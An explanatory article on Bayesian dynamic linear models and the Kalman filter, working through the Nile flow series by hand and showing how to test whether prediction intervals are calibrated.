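# Dynamic linear models for forecasting, and how their prediction intervals are checked

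## Models with changing coefficients and forecasts given as intervals

A dynamic linear model (DLM) is a statistical model for data recorded over time, such as monthly sales or the yearly flow of a river. It resembles an ordinary regression, but its coefficients can change from one period to the next, and their estimates are updated using Bayes' rule after each new observation. Forecasters use DLMs for sales, electricity demand, inflation and financial returns. Each forecast is a probability distribution, which gives ranges such as one that should contain next month's sales with 95% probability. Forecasters can check whether such ranges contain 95% of outcomes by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

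### Why fixed coefficients fail

An ordinary regression has one coefficient for each explanatory variable and uses it for the whole period. Suppose a shop sells about 100 units of a product in a normal week and takes two dollars off the price in one week out of ten. In the first year, each dollar off adds 50 units to the week's sales. Customers pay less attention to price every year, and by the fifth year a dollar off adds only 30. Weekly sales also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 units. An analyst who fits a regression to all five years finds the average effect, about 40 units per dollar, and forecasts 180 units for the next promotion. By the sixth year the effect is down to 25 units per dollar, so the promotion sells about 150.

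The regression's 95% range for a promotion week is also wrong. It runs from about 158 to 202 units, but only about one in five promotions in the sixth year falls inside it. A longer history of this kind would make the problem worse by giving a more precise estimate of an effect that no longer exists. Dropping the early years helps but leaves only a few promotions to learn from.

Drift of this kind occurs in real data. In *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, Döpper, MacKay and colleagues (2024) studied 133 categories of US consumer products from 2006 to 2019. They found that demand elasticities, which measure how strongly sales react to price, fell by 30%, mainly because shoppers became less sensitive to price. They warn that the trend may not extend to the whole economy, since earlier work on airlines had found price sensitivity rising. To handle the drift, they fitted a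 separate model for each category and year, 1,862 in all. That works with national scanner data, but a shop with five promotions a year needs to carry over some of what it learned last year.

### The two equations

A DLM does this with a pair of equations:

y_t = F_t′θ_t + v_t, with v_t ~ N(0, V_t)

θ_t = G_tθ_{t−1} + w_t, with w_t ~ N(0, W_t)

The observation equation, on the upper line, links the data to the coefficients. y_t is the observation at time t, and θ_t is the state, a column of coefficients that are not observed directly. F_t is a column of known numbers, one for each coefficient. The prime turns this column into a row, so F_t′θ_t is the sum of each coefficient times its known number. v_t is the noise in the data, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance V_t, the observation variance.

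The evolution equation, on the lower line, moves the coefficients forward by one period. The known matrix G_t carries the old state into the new one, and w_t is a random change with evolution variance W_t. The two noise terms are independent of each other and across periods. The initial state has a normal distribution with mean m_0 and variance C_0.

In the shop's case, F_t contains a 1 and the discount in dollars, and the state contains normal weekly sales and the effect of one dollar off. G_t is the identity matrix, so the coefficients change only through w_t. Setting W_t to zero gives the ordinary regression. F_t can also contain past values of the series (West, 2019, *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series*).

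Most DLMs combine a few standard parts:

| Part | State | F_t | Rows of G_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | μ_t | 1 | (1) |
| Level with trend | μ_t, β_t | 1, 0 | (1, 1), (0, 1) |
| Quarterly season | γ_t, γ_{t−1}, γ_{t−2} | 1, 0, 0 | (−1, −1, −1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) |
| Regression effect | b_t | x_t | (1) |

Without a trend, the level changes only by random noise each period. With a trend, the slope β is also added to the level, and the slope can vary randomly too. The four quarterly effects are assumed to roughly cancel over a year, so the seasonal rows set this quarter's effect to minus the sum of the previous three, plus noise. *KFAS* (2016), which describes an R package, includes the season in this form. Alternatively, the state can hold every seasonal effect, with G_t rotating the list each period so that the current effect is always at the top. *Variationally Inferred Sampling Through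 a Refined Bound for Probabilistic Programs* (2019) has an example with twelve effects.

To combine parts, a forecaster stacks their states, joins their F_t columns end to end and places their G_t matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix. *A Systematic Comparison of Forecasting for Gross Domestic Product* (2020) combines a level, a slope and three quarterly effects into one state of five numbers. Each part can drift at its own speed. Forecasters often set that speed with a discount factor, a number up to 1 that determines how fast old data lose weight, instead of choosing W_t directly. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives typical values between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 would mean no drift.

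### From one forecast to the next

The lecture slides *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models* include an example from the textbook by West and Harrison. A drug called Kurit sells about 100 units a month, and its maker expects a new advertising campaign to raise that to about 130. The model has only a level, with an observation variance of 100 and an evolution variance of 5.

The cycle starts with a prior for the state, a normal distribution with mean a_t and variance R_t. For the first month the mean is 130 and the variance is 405, which is the company's initial uncertainty of 400 plus 5 for drift. The sales forecast has mean f_t, also 130, and variance Q_t, which is 505 because the noise in monthly sales adds 100. The company then sells 150 units, so the forecast error e_t is 20. Bayes' rule combines the prior with this observation into a posterior with mean m_t and variance C_t. The posterior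 mean is the prior mean plus the error multiplied by the gain A_t, which for a single level is R_t divided by Q_t. Here the gain is 0.80, so the estimated level rises to 146 and its variance drops to 80. Adding 5 to this variance for another month of drift turns the posterior into the next prior.

In the second month sales are 136, ten below the forecast, and the gain is down to 0.46 because the company now knows more about the level. By the tenth month the gain is 0.20.

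A forecaster can intervene between a posterior and the next prior. After nine months a competing drug leaves the market, and Kurit's maker expects demand to double to 286 units but is very unsure of the figure. It sets the prior mean of the level to 286 and adds 900 to the variance. This raises the gain from 0.2 to 0.9, so if 326 units then sell, the estimated level rises from 286 to 322.

Between months the company needs to keep only m_t and C_t. Each step of the cycle turns one normal distribution into another, and a mean and a variance determine a normal distribution. The next state depends on the past only through the current state, so the old sales figures add nothing to the forecasts once the company has the current posterior. The shop's two-coefficient model needs five stored numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance), and the five-part GDP state needs twenty, however long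 the series grows.

The alternative is to refit the model to all the data every day. Pollock's *Recursive Estimation in Econometrics* (2005) shows that if the coefficients never change, updating the last estimate gives the same answer as refitting from the same prior. Updating then only saves computation, since each update divides by a single number where a refit has to invert a matrix. If the coefficients drift, the answers differ. An ordinary refit gives a promotion from five years ago the same weight as last week's, whereas a DLM increases the variance of the state before every observation, which gives older data less weight.

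This simple updating depends on V_t and W_t being known. If the observation variance is constant but unknown, the method requires storing only two more numbers, but estimating W_t from the data requires going back through the series. If F_t contains unobserved factors, as West notes, the simple updating no longer works and simulation is needed instead.

### Where the model came from

Pollock traces the updating method to Carl Friedrich Gauss, who showed in the 1820s how least-squares estimates change when one more equation is added. Statisticians ignored the passage for well over a century, and few people noticed when R. L. Plackett rediscovered the method in 1950. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman, who was working on control theory and apparently knew of neither predecessor, derived it again for systems whose state changes over time. Engineers adopted the Kalman filter quickly, but economists took longer.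 Pollock suspects that economists preferred to think of their models as breaking at identifiable dates rather than having coefficients that change gradually.

The Bayesian version grew out of commercial forecasting. Jeff Harrison came from industry to found the statistics department at the University of Warwick in 1972. In 1971, he and Stevens had published a method for short-term forecasting, motivated by the errors conventional systems made when a trend changed. After each data point, their method gave the probability that the trend had changed. It also produced whole distributions for the trend and slope, because later decisions depended on them. Their 1976 paper set out the general model. In *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Harrison, his former student Smith writes that Harrison's work with Stevens had a profound effect on the discipline.

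Mike West joined Harrison at Warwick in 1981. Their book, *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* (1989), grew out of teaching and company projects, including demand forecasting for the chemical company ICI and revenue forecasting for IBM, as West recalls in *A Conversation with Mike West* (Lopes and Ascolani, 2025). West wrote the first version of the accompanying software in three months in 1984. Thirty years after the book appeared, he still placed DLMs "at the heart of many applications".

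### What makes a forecast distribution good

A predictive distribution is the probability distribution of a future observation given the data so far. For tomorrow's rainfall, it describes how likely each possible amount is. A prediction interval is a range taken from that distribution, such as 2 to 14 millimetres with a probability of 80%. The 80% is the nominal coverage. If a forecaster issues an 80% interval on each of 100 days and the rainfall lands inside it on 71 of them, the empirical coverage is 71%.

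A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance every morning and be calibrated over the year, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A forecaster who gives 5% on some days and 90% on others, and sees rain at those rates, has sharper forecasts. Sharpness is the narrowness of the predictive distributions, and it is useful only when the forecasts are calibrated, because anyone can narrow an interval by overstating how much they know.

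Intervals can have the right coverage on average and still be too wide in some conditions and too narrow in others. For example, 80% intervals that contain 95% of outcomes in the dry half of the year and 65% in the wet half have an average coverage of exactly 80%. In the simulations of *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), the 80% intervals of TimesFM-3, Google's pretrained forecasting model, covered between 80% and 83% of outcomes at every series length when averaged over nine kinds of series, but between 58% and 92% in individual scenarios. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for birth rates. The 95% intervals of its neural model had close to nominal coverage on average, but they contained every observation in 57% of populations and fewer than 80% of observations in 6%. Some of that variation would occur by chance, because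 each population has data for a limited number of years.

The width of prediction intervals matters as well as their coverage. In *Foundation or Formula?*, the 80% intervals of every classical method contained at least 97% of outcomes on the simulated series with a sudden break, because the break inflated the estimated variance. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89% of outcomes, much closer to the stated 80%.

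*Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) applies both criteria to models with drifting coefficients that forecast several economic series together. Linking the coefficients' drift through common factors shortened the intervals for output by up to 20%. The paper also formally tests whether misses cluster in time, which they should not. For output growth and interest rates, the models rarely had both correct coverage and misses that were well scattered in time.

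### Intervals for coefficients and intervals for observations

A DLM yields intervals for both the state and the data, and they are easy to confuse. After nine months Kurit's level has a posterior mean of 143 and a variance of 20, so a 95% interval for the level runs from about 134 to 152. The forecast for next month's sales has the same mean but a variance of 125, the sum of 20 for the uncertain level, 5 for drift and 100 for monthly noise. Its 95% interval runs from about 121 to 165. Even if the level were known exactly, the noise of 100 would remain in the sales forecast. A stock manager who used the narrower interval to forecast next month's sales would find them inside it only about 57% of the time. The narrower interval is the right one for judging whether the campaign raised average demand.

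The two kinds of interval also have to be checked differently. With real data, researchers can check only the intervals for observations, because next month's sales will be known in a month but the level is never observed. To check an interval for the state, they have to simulate data from a level they have chosen. *Bayesian Seasonal Adjustment for Survey Time Series* (2026) does this for models of Australian survey data, with 500 simulated series for each region. The model's parameters have to be estimated again from each series, as they would be in practice. The empirical coverage for a given month is the share of the 500 series in which the true level lies inside its 95% interval.

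## The annual flow of the Nile: the update worked by hand

The Nile's annual flow at Aswan is a standard series for teaching DLMs because a model with only a level fits it reasonably well. The statistical software R includes the 100 values from 1871 to 1970. R Documentation's *Flow of the River Nile* gives the unit as 100 million cubic metres, so the 1871 value of 1120 is 112 billion cubic metres. It also notes an apparent change in the flow near 1898.

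The local level model for these data is

y_t = θ_t + v_t

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + w_t

θ_t is the river's underlying flow in year t, and the observation variance V and evolution variance W are constant. The calculations below use V = 15,099 and W = 1,469. These are maximum likelihood estimates, the values under which the recorded flows are most probable. Pelagatti (2011), in *State Space Methods in Ox/SsfPack*, obtained them to within rounding, and so did R's own routine in *Stochastic level model*. They mean that a typical year lands about 123 units from the level, while the level itself moves by about 38 units a year.

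### Deriving the update

As with Kurit, the prior for this year's level has mean m_{t−1} and variance R_t = C_{t−1} + W, and the forecast of the flow has mean f_t = m_{t−1} and variance Q_t = R_t + V.

Before we observe the flow, the level and the flow have a joint normal distribution. Their covariance is R_t, the variance of the level, because the flow is the level plus independent noise.

Now take the level's distance from its mean, subtract some multiple A of the forecast error e_t = y_t − f_t, and give the remainder a name:

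u = (θ_t − f_t) − A e_t

The covariance of u with e_t is R_t − A Q_t, which is zero if A = R_t / Q_t. Normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so with this choice of A the flow carries no information about u. After the forecaster sees the flow, u still has mean zero and variance

R_t − 2A R_t + A² Q_t = R_t(1 − A) = A V

where the last step holds because 1 − A equals V / Q_t. Since θ_t is f_t + A e_t + u, and e_t is now a known number, the posterior is normal with

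m_t = f_t + A_t e_t

C_t = A_t V

The gain R_t / Q_t is also the share of the forecast variance that comes from uncertainty about the level. If that share is 27%, the forecaster attributes 27% of any error in forecasting next year's flow to the level and the rest to noise.

### The first years

The data begin in 1871, so the forecaster starts with a very large variance for the level. R is then almost as large as Q, the gain is almost 1, and the posterior after the first flow has a mean of about 1120 and a variance of about V.

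For 1872, R is 15,099 + 1,469 = 16,568 and Q is 16,568 + 15,099 = 31,667. The standard deviation of the forecast is the square root of Q, about 178. Under a normal distribution, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast, from 771 to 1469. The observed flow is 1160, which is 40 above the forecast. The gain is 16,568 / 31,667 = 0.52, so the level rises by 21 to 1141, and its variance falls to 0.52 × 15,099, or about 7,900. Adding 1,469 to that variance gives R for 1873.

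| Year | Forecast | Q | 95% interval | Flow | Error | Gain | New level | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1872 | 1120 | 31,667 | 771–1469 | 1160 | 40 | 0.52 | 1141 | 7,900 |
| 1873 | 1141 | 24,468 | 834–1448 | 963 | −178 | 0.38 | 1073 | 5,781 |
| 1874 | 1073 | 22,349 | 780–1366 | 1210 | 137 | 0.32 | 1117 | 4,898 |
| 1875 | 1117 | 21,466 | 830–1404 | 1160 | 43 | 0.30 | 1130 | 4,479 |
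| 1876 | 1130 | 21,047 | 846–1414 | 1160 | 30 | 0.28 | 1138 | 4,267 |
| 1877 | 1138 | 20,835 | 856–1421 | 813 | −325 | 0.28 | 1049 | 4,157 |

The columns for Q, the gain and the variance do not depend on the flows, so anyone who knew V and W could have calculated them in 1870. The large forecast error in 1877 therefore does not widen the interval for 1878, because a forecaster who is certain of V and W has to attribute the error to chance.

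The gain stops falling when each new flow removes as much variance as the drift adds. *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models* gives the limit in terms of the ratio r = W / V:

A = (r / 2) (√(1 + 4/r) − 1)

For the Nile, r is 0.0973 and the limit is 0.267. The filter reaches this limit to two decimal places by 1879. From then on, the level has a variance of about 4,032, Q is about 20,600, and every one-step 95% interval extends about 281 units on either side of the forecast.

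If W were zero, the gain would keep shrinking. *Dynamic Linear Models with R* (Petris, Petrone and Campagnoli, 2007) illustrates this with a castaway who repeatedly measures the distance from a small island to the coast. The island doesn't move, so each measurement counts for less than the one before. With little prior knowledge, the gain after n measurements is close to 1/n. A castaway in a drifting lifeboat has to keep paying attention to new measurements. With a gain of 0.267, the latest Nile flow has a weight of 0.267 in the estimated level, the one before it 0.196 and the one before that 0.143. The last ten flows carry more than 95% of the weight. These forecasts are the same as those from exponential smoothing, a much older rule of thumb (Commandeur, Koopman and Ooms, 2011, *Statistical Software for State Space Methods*). The weights shrink by a factor of 0.73 for each year further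 back. This is the model's discount factor, which the stock-return case takes up.

### Several coefficients at once

With a column of coefficients the argument is the same, but the variances become matrices. The prior for the state is

a_t = G_t m_{t−1}

R_t = G_t C_{t−1} G_t′ + W_t

The forecast is

f_t = F_t′ a_t

Q_t = F_t′ R_t F_t + V_t

and the update is

A_t = R_t F_t / Q_t

m_t = a_t + A_t e_t

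C_t = R_t − A_t A_t′ Q_t

R_t F_t is the covariance of each coefficient with the observation, so the gain is now a column with one entry per coefficient. Setting F and G to 1 gives back the Nile formulas.

For the shop with price promotions, suppose that the prior for normal weekly sales has mean 100 and variance 16, the prior for the effect of a dollar off has mean 40 and variance 25, the two are uncorrelated, and V is 100. In a week with two dollars off, F is (1, 2) and the forecast is 180 with a variance of 16 + 4 × 25 + 100 = 216. The gain is (16/216, 50/216), or about (0.07, 0.23). If the shop sells only 150 units, the error of −30 lowers the estimate of normal sales by about 2 units and the estimated effect of a dollar off by about 7. The effect of a dollar off, which contributed more to the forecast variance, receives the larger correction. The update also leaves the two coefficients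 with a negative covariance of about −3.7, because one week's sales give more information about their combined effect than about either one separately. In the next ordinary week, when F is (1, 0), sales above the forecast will therefore raise the estimate of normal sales and slightly lower the estimated effect of a dollar off.

### Ten years ahead, and a year without a record

The flow k years after year t equals the level in year t, plus k yearly changes in the level, plus one year's noise. These are independent, so their variances add:

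Q_t(k) = C_t + kW + V

The forecast mean stays at m_t for every k, since the level is as likely to rise as to fall. After the last flow, in 1970, the estimated level of the Nile is 798. The interval for 1971 runs from 517 to 1080. For 1980 the forecast variance is 4,032 + 14,690 + 15,099 = 33,821, and the interval runs from 438 to 1159. Uncertainty about the level accounts for 27% of the variance one year ahead and 55% ten years ahead, so the value of W matters far more for the ten-year forecast.

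The same method handles a missing year. If the record for 1873 had been lost, the forecaster would have had no observation to correct the prior. Commandeur and colleagues set both the gain and the error to zero for such a year, so the posterior equals the prior. The level would stay at 1141 with a variance of 9,369, and another year of drift would raise the variance to 10,838. The interval for 1874 would run from 825 to 1457, about 45 units wider than the one in the table and identical to the two-step interval from 1872. Commandeur and colleagues also compute forecasts this way, by adding missing years to the end of a series.

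### Learning V from the errors

The calculations so far assume that V and W are known. If V is constant but unknown, the update has an exact extension, as long as the forecaster can fix the ratio of W to V. The gains depend only on that ratio, so the value of V affects the width of the intervals but not the estimates of the level.

Write Q*_t for Q_t / V, which the ratio determines. If the model is right, e_t² / Q*_t equals V on average, so every error is a rough measurement of V. A gamma distribution for 1/V stores these measurements in two numbers, a count n and a sum d:

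n_t = n_{t−1} + 1

d_t = d_{t−1} + e_t² / Q*_t

This is a conjugate update, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior. The current estimate of V is S_t = d_t / n_t. The forecast is no longer normal, because it averages normal distributions over all the plausible values of V. It is a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, with n_{t−1} degrees of freedom. Its 95% interval is

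f_t ± T √(S_{t−1} Q*_t)

where T replaces 1.96 and is larger when n is small. *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models* derives these steps for the local level model. *Dynamic Ordering Learning in Multivariate Forecasting* (2021) uses the same gamma and Student-t pair for each of several series and also lets V change over time, which matters for stock returns.

Suppose a forecaster guesses in 1871 that V is 10,000 and gives the guess the weight of four years of data, so that n is 4 and d is 40,000. With four degrees of freedom, T is 2.78, and the interval for 1872 runs from 718 to 1522. The small error that year adds only 763 to d and lowers the estimate of V to 8,153. By 1877 the estimate is 8,327, and the interval runs from 896 to 1381. That year's flow of 813 is far below it and raises the estimate to 15,171. The miss also widens the interval, which extends 321 units each way for 1878, compared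 with 242 for 1877. By 1970, n is 103 and T is 1.98, and the interval for 1971 is 516 to 1081, within one unit of the normal interval at both ends.

### What to do about W

This shortcut does not work for W. Changing the ratio of W to V changes every gain from 1872 onwards, so two running totals cannot summarise the evidence about W in the past flows.

The simplest approach is to plug in estimates of V and W. The likelihood of a pair (V, W) is the product, over all the years, of the density that each one-step forecast gave to the flow that followed. One run of the filter computes this likelihood, and an optimiser searches for the pair that maximises it. Pelagatti's search gives W = 1,469 with a standard error of 1,271, so a century of data leaves W uncertain by a factor of several. V is much better determined, at 15,098 with a standard error of 3,139. *Stochastic level model* also fits the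 model with the initial level as another parameter to estimate, which lowers W to 1,218 and raises V to 15,337.

Plugging in an estimate leaves all this out. The table shows the settled filter with V held at 15,099 and W set one standard error below and above its estimate.

| W | Gain | 95% interval, 1 year ahead | 95% interval, 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0.11 | ±255 | ±268 |
| 1,469 | 0.27 | ±281 | ±360 |
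| 2,740 | 0.34 | ±298 | ±428 |

The choice hardly matters for next year's flow, but for the flow in ten years, the widest interval is 60% wider than the narrowest. The plugged-in forecast uses only the middle row and ignores the possibility that one of the others is right.

Bayesian methods average over the rows instead. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of simulation methods that draw a long sequence of values from a posterior with no simple formula. Petris (2009), in *dlm*, describes a sampler that alternates between the levels and the variances:

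1. Given current values of V and W, run the filter forward through the century. Draw a value for the 1970 level from its posterior, then work backward, drawing each year's level given the one just drawn for the following year.
2. Given that complete path of levels, every v_t and w_t is a known number. Draw a new V from a distribution based on the sum of the squared v_t, and a new W in the same way from the w_t.

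*Dynamic model* (Lopes, 2026) shows that, in the backward pass, the level in year t has mean (1 − B)m_t + Bθ_{t+1} and variance BW, where B is C_t / (C_t + W). For the settled Nile filter, B is 0.73, so the mean is closer to the next year's level than to m_t, and the standard deviation is about 33. Each round gives a new pair of variances, V and W, and forecasts made from all the pairs together include the uncertainty about the variances. In Lopes's example, which has 100 observations simulated with V = 1 and W = 0.5, the draws of W range up to about 2, four times the true value.

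The drawback of MCMC is that it does not turn each posterior into the next prior. When the 1971 flow arrives, it changes the posterior of V, of W and of every past level, so the sampler has to run through the whole series again. Petris uses 1,100 rounds for a short series on British gas consumption and discards the first 100. That takes little time for one river, but the time adds up for a firm that updates thousands of series each night.

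Particle filters are meant to restore the cycle. The forecaster keeps several thousand guesses, called particles, each with its own level, V and W. When a flow arrives, the algorithm copies the particles that predicted it well and drops those that predicted it badly. This works for the level, because levels change every year and the copies soon differ. V and W stay fixed, so copying can only reduce the number of distinct values, and after enough years nearly all the particles share the same few. Carvalho, Johannes and colleagues (2010), in *Particle Learning and Smoothing*, call this approach "natural but unsuccessful". Their version keeps running sums of the squared noise and the squared level changes along each particle's history, and uses those sums to draw a new V and W for the particle every year.

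In their simulations this method beat other particle filters and was competitive with MCMC. *Bayesian Conditional Density Filtering* (2014), which proposes a rival method, had less success with it on a closely related model. The particles centred on the right levels but their variance was much too large, presumably because they estimated the noise variances poorly. Simulation error also builds up over a long series, and Carvalho and colleagues advise checking case by case how many particles are enough. *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* (2025) tackles the same problem for nonlinear models.

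The Nile model is small enough for an easier method. A forecaster can lay out a grid of a few hundred pairs (V, W), run an exact filter for each, and every year multiply each pair's weight by the forecast density of the new flow under that pair. The forecast is the weighted mixture of the filters' forecasts. This method still updates the forecast each year and needs no simulation, but the grid becomes unmanageable with more than a few unknown variances.

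*Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation for State-Space Models Using the Non-Gaussian Filter* (2026) puts the unknown parameters into the state, lets them drift and compares the result with maximum likelihood. The estimated trend hardly changes. This agrees with the table, where the problem with W mainly affects intervals several years ahead.

### The drop of 1899

At the end of 1898 the estimated level is 1133, and the prediction interval for 1899 runs from 852 to 1414. The actual flow in 1899 is 774. Dividing the error of −359 by the forecast's standard deviation of 143.5 gives a standardised error of −2.50. If the model were correct, an error larger than this in either direction would occur about once in 80 years.

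The flows average 1098 before 1899 and 850 from 1899 onwards, so the river did not return to its earlier level. Once settled, the filter closes 27% of the remaining gap between its estimate and the new level each year, so it needs more than two years to close half the gap and over seven to close 90%. The estimated level falls from 1133 to 1037, 985, 955 and, after the flow of 1902, 885. All four forecasts from 1899 to 1902 are more than 100 units too high, but only the one for 1899 counts as a miss, because the intervals are wide enough to contain the other three flows.

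A forecaster with reason to expect a change could raise W for 1899 alone, just as Kurit's maker added variance when its competitor withdrew. Setting W to 40,000 allows the level to move by about 200 units.

| Year | Flow | Forecast with W = 1,469 throughout | Forecast with W = 40,000 in 1899 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 774 | 1133 ± 281 | 1133 ± 477 |
| 1900 | 840 | 1037 ± 281 | 866 ± 327 |
| 1901 | 874 | 985 ± 281 | 854 ± 300 |
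| 1902 | 694 | 955 ± 281 | 861 ± 290 |
| 1903 | 940 | 885 ± 281 | 809 ± 286 |

The forecast for 1899 is no better, but its interval is wide enough to contain the flow. The gain that year is 0.74, and by 1900 the level is close to its new value. The intervals then narrow to their usual width over a few years.

The same step can do harm when there is no reason for it from outside the data. In 1877 the standardised error was −2.25, not much smaller than in 1899. A forecaster who reacted by redoing the update with W = 40,000 would have cut the level to 896 and issued an interval of 569 to 1223 for 1878. The flow was 1230 that year and 1370 the next. The 1878 flow was well inside the ordinary filter's interval. A single low year looks much the same whether it is an outlier or the start of a new regime, and a forecaster can tell which only from the years that follow.

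Outside knowledge might have helped in 1899, depending on the cause of the drop, which is disputed. Petris attributes it to the construction of a dam at Aswan, which he dates to 1898. Macneill, Tang and Jandhyala (1991), in *A search for the source of the nile's change‐points*, suspected changes in measurement and in the politics of the river, and named a long-term shift in climate as the competing explanation. Past Global Changes, a research network on past climates, puts the average at 110 billion cubic metres before 1900 and 85 billion afterwards, and treats the fall as evidence of how strongly the Nile responds to rainfall. An engineer at Aswan would have known about a new dam or gauge, but nobody could have known in advance about a lasting change in the rains.

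With hindsight, an analyst can add the break to the model. Pelagatti includes a one-off shift in the level at the end of the 1890s and estimates it at −248. W then falls from 1,469 to practically zero, and the log-likelihood rises by about 10. Petris estimates a separate multiplier on W for 1899 and also finds the level essentially constant before and after. Most of the drift in the original model seems to have been this one drop, which the model spread over the century as small yearly changes.

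A constant level of 850 since 1899, with Pelagatti's V of 16,136, gives an interval of about 599 to 1101 for both 1971 and 1980. The drifting model gives a wider interval for 1980, 438 to 1159. The narrower interval is right only if no break like the one in 1899 happens again. Macneill and colleagues found further changes in the mean in 1954 and 1965, and correlation between successive years after 1907, so even the constant level is open to doubt. A forecaster who thinks another break is possible should prefer the wider interval, even though the drifting model describes the past less well.

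### Counting the intervals that held

The one-step 95% intervals contained 95 of the 99 flows from 1872 to 1970, or 96%, and missed those of 1877, 1899, 1913 and 1916. The 50% intervals, which extend about 97 units either side of the forecast once the filter settles, contained 52 of the 99. The Student-t intervals, for which V is estimated as the data arrive, missed the same four years. The count of four misses is a weak test of the 95% intervals because it is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about 90% to 99%.

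Coverage is worth checking at two nominal levels because it can be about right at one and wrong at the other. *Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Streamflow Models with Application to the Camastra Basin* (2026) applies a Kalman filter to a much longer river record. Its 95% intervals contained 97.1% of the flows, close to the nominal level, but its 50% intervals contained 91.3%. The errors were far smaller than the model predicted in dry periods and far larger when the river was rising. Among the highest tenth of flows, where a flood forecaster most needs the interval, the 95% intervals contained only 75.1%.

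The good score on the Nile data has a different weakness, because V and W are estimated from the same 100 flows that the intervals are supposed to predict. Maximum likelihood scales the variances so that the 99 squared standardised errors average exactly 1, which gives the intervals the right average width by construction. A check on these data can still show that the errors have the wrong shape or come in runs, which the tests in the simulated-series case look for, but it can hardly show that the intervals are too narrow overall.

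A forecaster working at the time would have done worse. Only 28 flows were available at the end of 1898, and Macneill and colleagues found that the early flows behaved like independent noise around a fixed mean, so a sensible estimate of W would have been close to zero. With W at zero and V learned from the errors, the 95% interval for 1899 runs from 816 to 1380 and misses the observed flow. The gain is only 1/29 by then, so the level barely moves. All nine flows from 1899 to 1907 are below their forecasts, and three are outside their 95% intervals. The 1899 drop accounts for much of the size of the W that makes the century's intervals look well calibrated, so a forecaster could not have estimated that value before the drop.

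## A simulated series: what each calibration check can detect

Nobody knows the true V and W for the Nile, so its data cannot show whether a check would have exposed a wrong model. Simulation makes this test possible because the researcher chooses V and W, generates the noise and drift from them, and then runs filters with right and wrong settings on the resulting series.

The simulated series follows the local level model with V = 1 and W = 0.1, almost the same ratio as the Nile estimates. A filter with the correct variances settles to a gain of 0.27 and a forecast variance of 1.37, so its 95% intervals extend 2.29 either side of the forecast. The figures below are long-run values for settled filters, calculated from formulas, so they contain no simulation error. Results that depend on the number of forecasts assume 500.

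### The errors of a filter with the wrong gain

Suppose two forecasters both know V, but one believes that W is 0.001 and the other believes that it is 1. The small W produces a slow filter with a settled gain of 0.03, and the large W produces a fast filter with a settled gain of 0.62. Each filter computes a forecast variance Q, which is right only if the series drifts at the assumed speed.

To find the actual variance of the errors, take any fixed gain A and write d_t for θ_t − m_t, the distance between the true level and its estimate after the update. The next forecast error includes the distance left over from the previous period, the new drift and the new noise:

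e_t = d_{t−1} + w_t + v_t

The update then removes a share A of that error from the distance:

d_t = (1 − A)(d_{t−1} + w_t) − A v_t

The terms on the right are independent. Once the filter has settled, d_t and d_{t−1} have the same variance D, which therefore satisfies

D = (1 − A)²(D + W) + A²V

Solving for D and adding W + V gives the variance of the forecast errors:

S = (W + 2AV) / (A(2 − A))

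V and W here are the true values, and the forecaster's beliefs enter only through A. With the right gain, S is 1.37 and equals Q. An interval covers the outcome when a normal error with variance S is within 1.96√Q of zero. That limit is only 1.22 actual standard deviations of the error for the slow filter and 2.54 for the fast filter.

| Assumed W | Gain | Stated variance Q | Actual variance S | 50% intervals cover | 80% intervals cover | 95% intervals cover |
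|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 2.65 | 33% | 58% | 78% |
| 0.1 (true) | 0.27 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.62 | 1.56 | 62% | 90% | 99% |

Underestimating the drift is more dangerous than overestimating it. As the gain falls towards zero, S grows without limit, because the estimate lags further and further behind the level. A gain that is too high does limited harm. Even with a gain of 1, where the forecast is the latest observation, S is only W + 2V, or 2.1.

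### How far coverage can stray by chance

If n forecasts are calibrated and their misses are independent, the number of outcomes inside intervals with nominal coverage c has a binomial distribution, so the empirical coverage has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/n). With 500 forecasts this is 1.0 percentage point at the 95% level, 1.8 at 80% and 2.2 at 50%. The slow filter's 78% is therefore too far from the nominal level to be plausibly explained by chance. The fast filter's error is easier to detect at the 80% level, where coverage is 5.7 standard errors too high, than at the 95% level, where it is 4.0 too high.

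Kupiec's test, which banks use on their risk models, turns the count into a decision. If x outcomes miss and the nominal miss rate is p, the statistic is

LR = 2 [ x ln(x / (np)) + (n − x) ln((n − x) / (n(1 − p))) ]

The likelihood-ratio test of coverage compares the likelihood of the misses at their observed rate with their likelihood at the nominal rate. If the intervals are calibrated, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, and the test rejects calibration above that value. For 500 forecasts at the 95% level, it does not reject if there are 17 to 35 misses. The slow filter would have about 111 misses and the fast filter about 6, both outside that range.

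Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, points out that testing ten levels separately at the 5% significance level would wrongly reject a perfect forecaster about 40% of the time if the tests were independent. The true figure is somewhat lower because all ten tests use the same outcomes. Valentin recommends a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between nominal and empirical coverage over all levels. With n forecasts and an accepted false-alarm rate of α, the gap should stay below √(ln(2/α) / (2n)), which is 6 percentage points for n = 500 and α = 5%. The largest gap is about 22 points for the slow filter and 12 for the fast one.

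With enough data, these tests reject every model that is only approximately right. To address this, Valentin proposes letting the user set a tolerance, typically between 1 and 5 points. Where overconfidence is the danger, Valentin also proposes rejecting a forecaster only when its coverage is too low. The fast filter would pass such a test, even though its intervals are 38% wider than the right model's.

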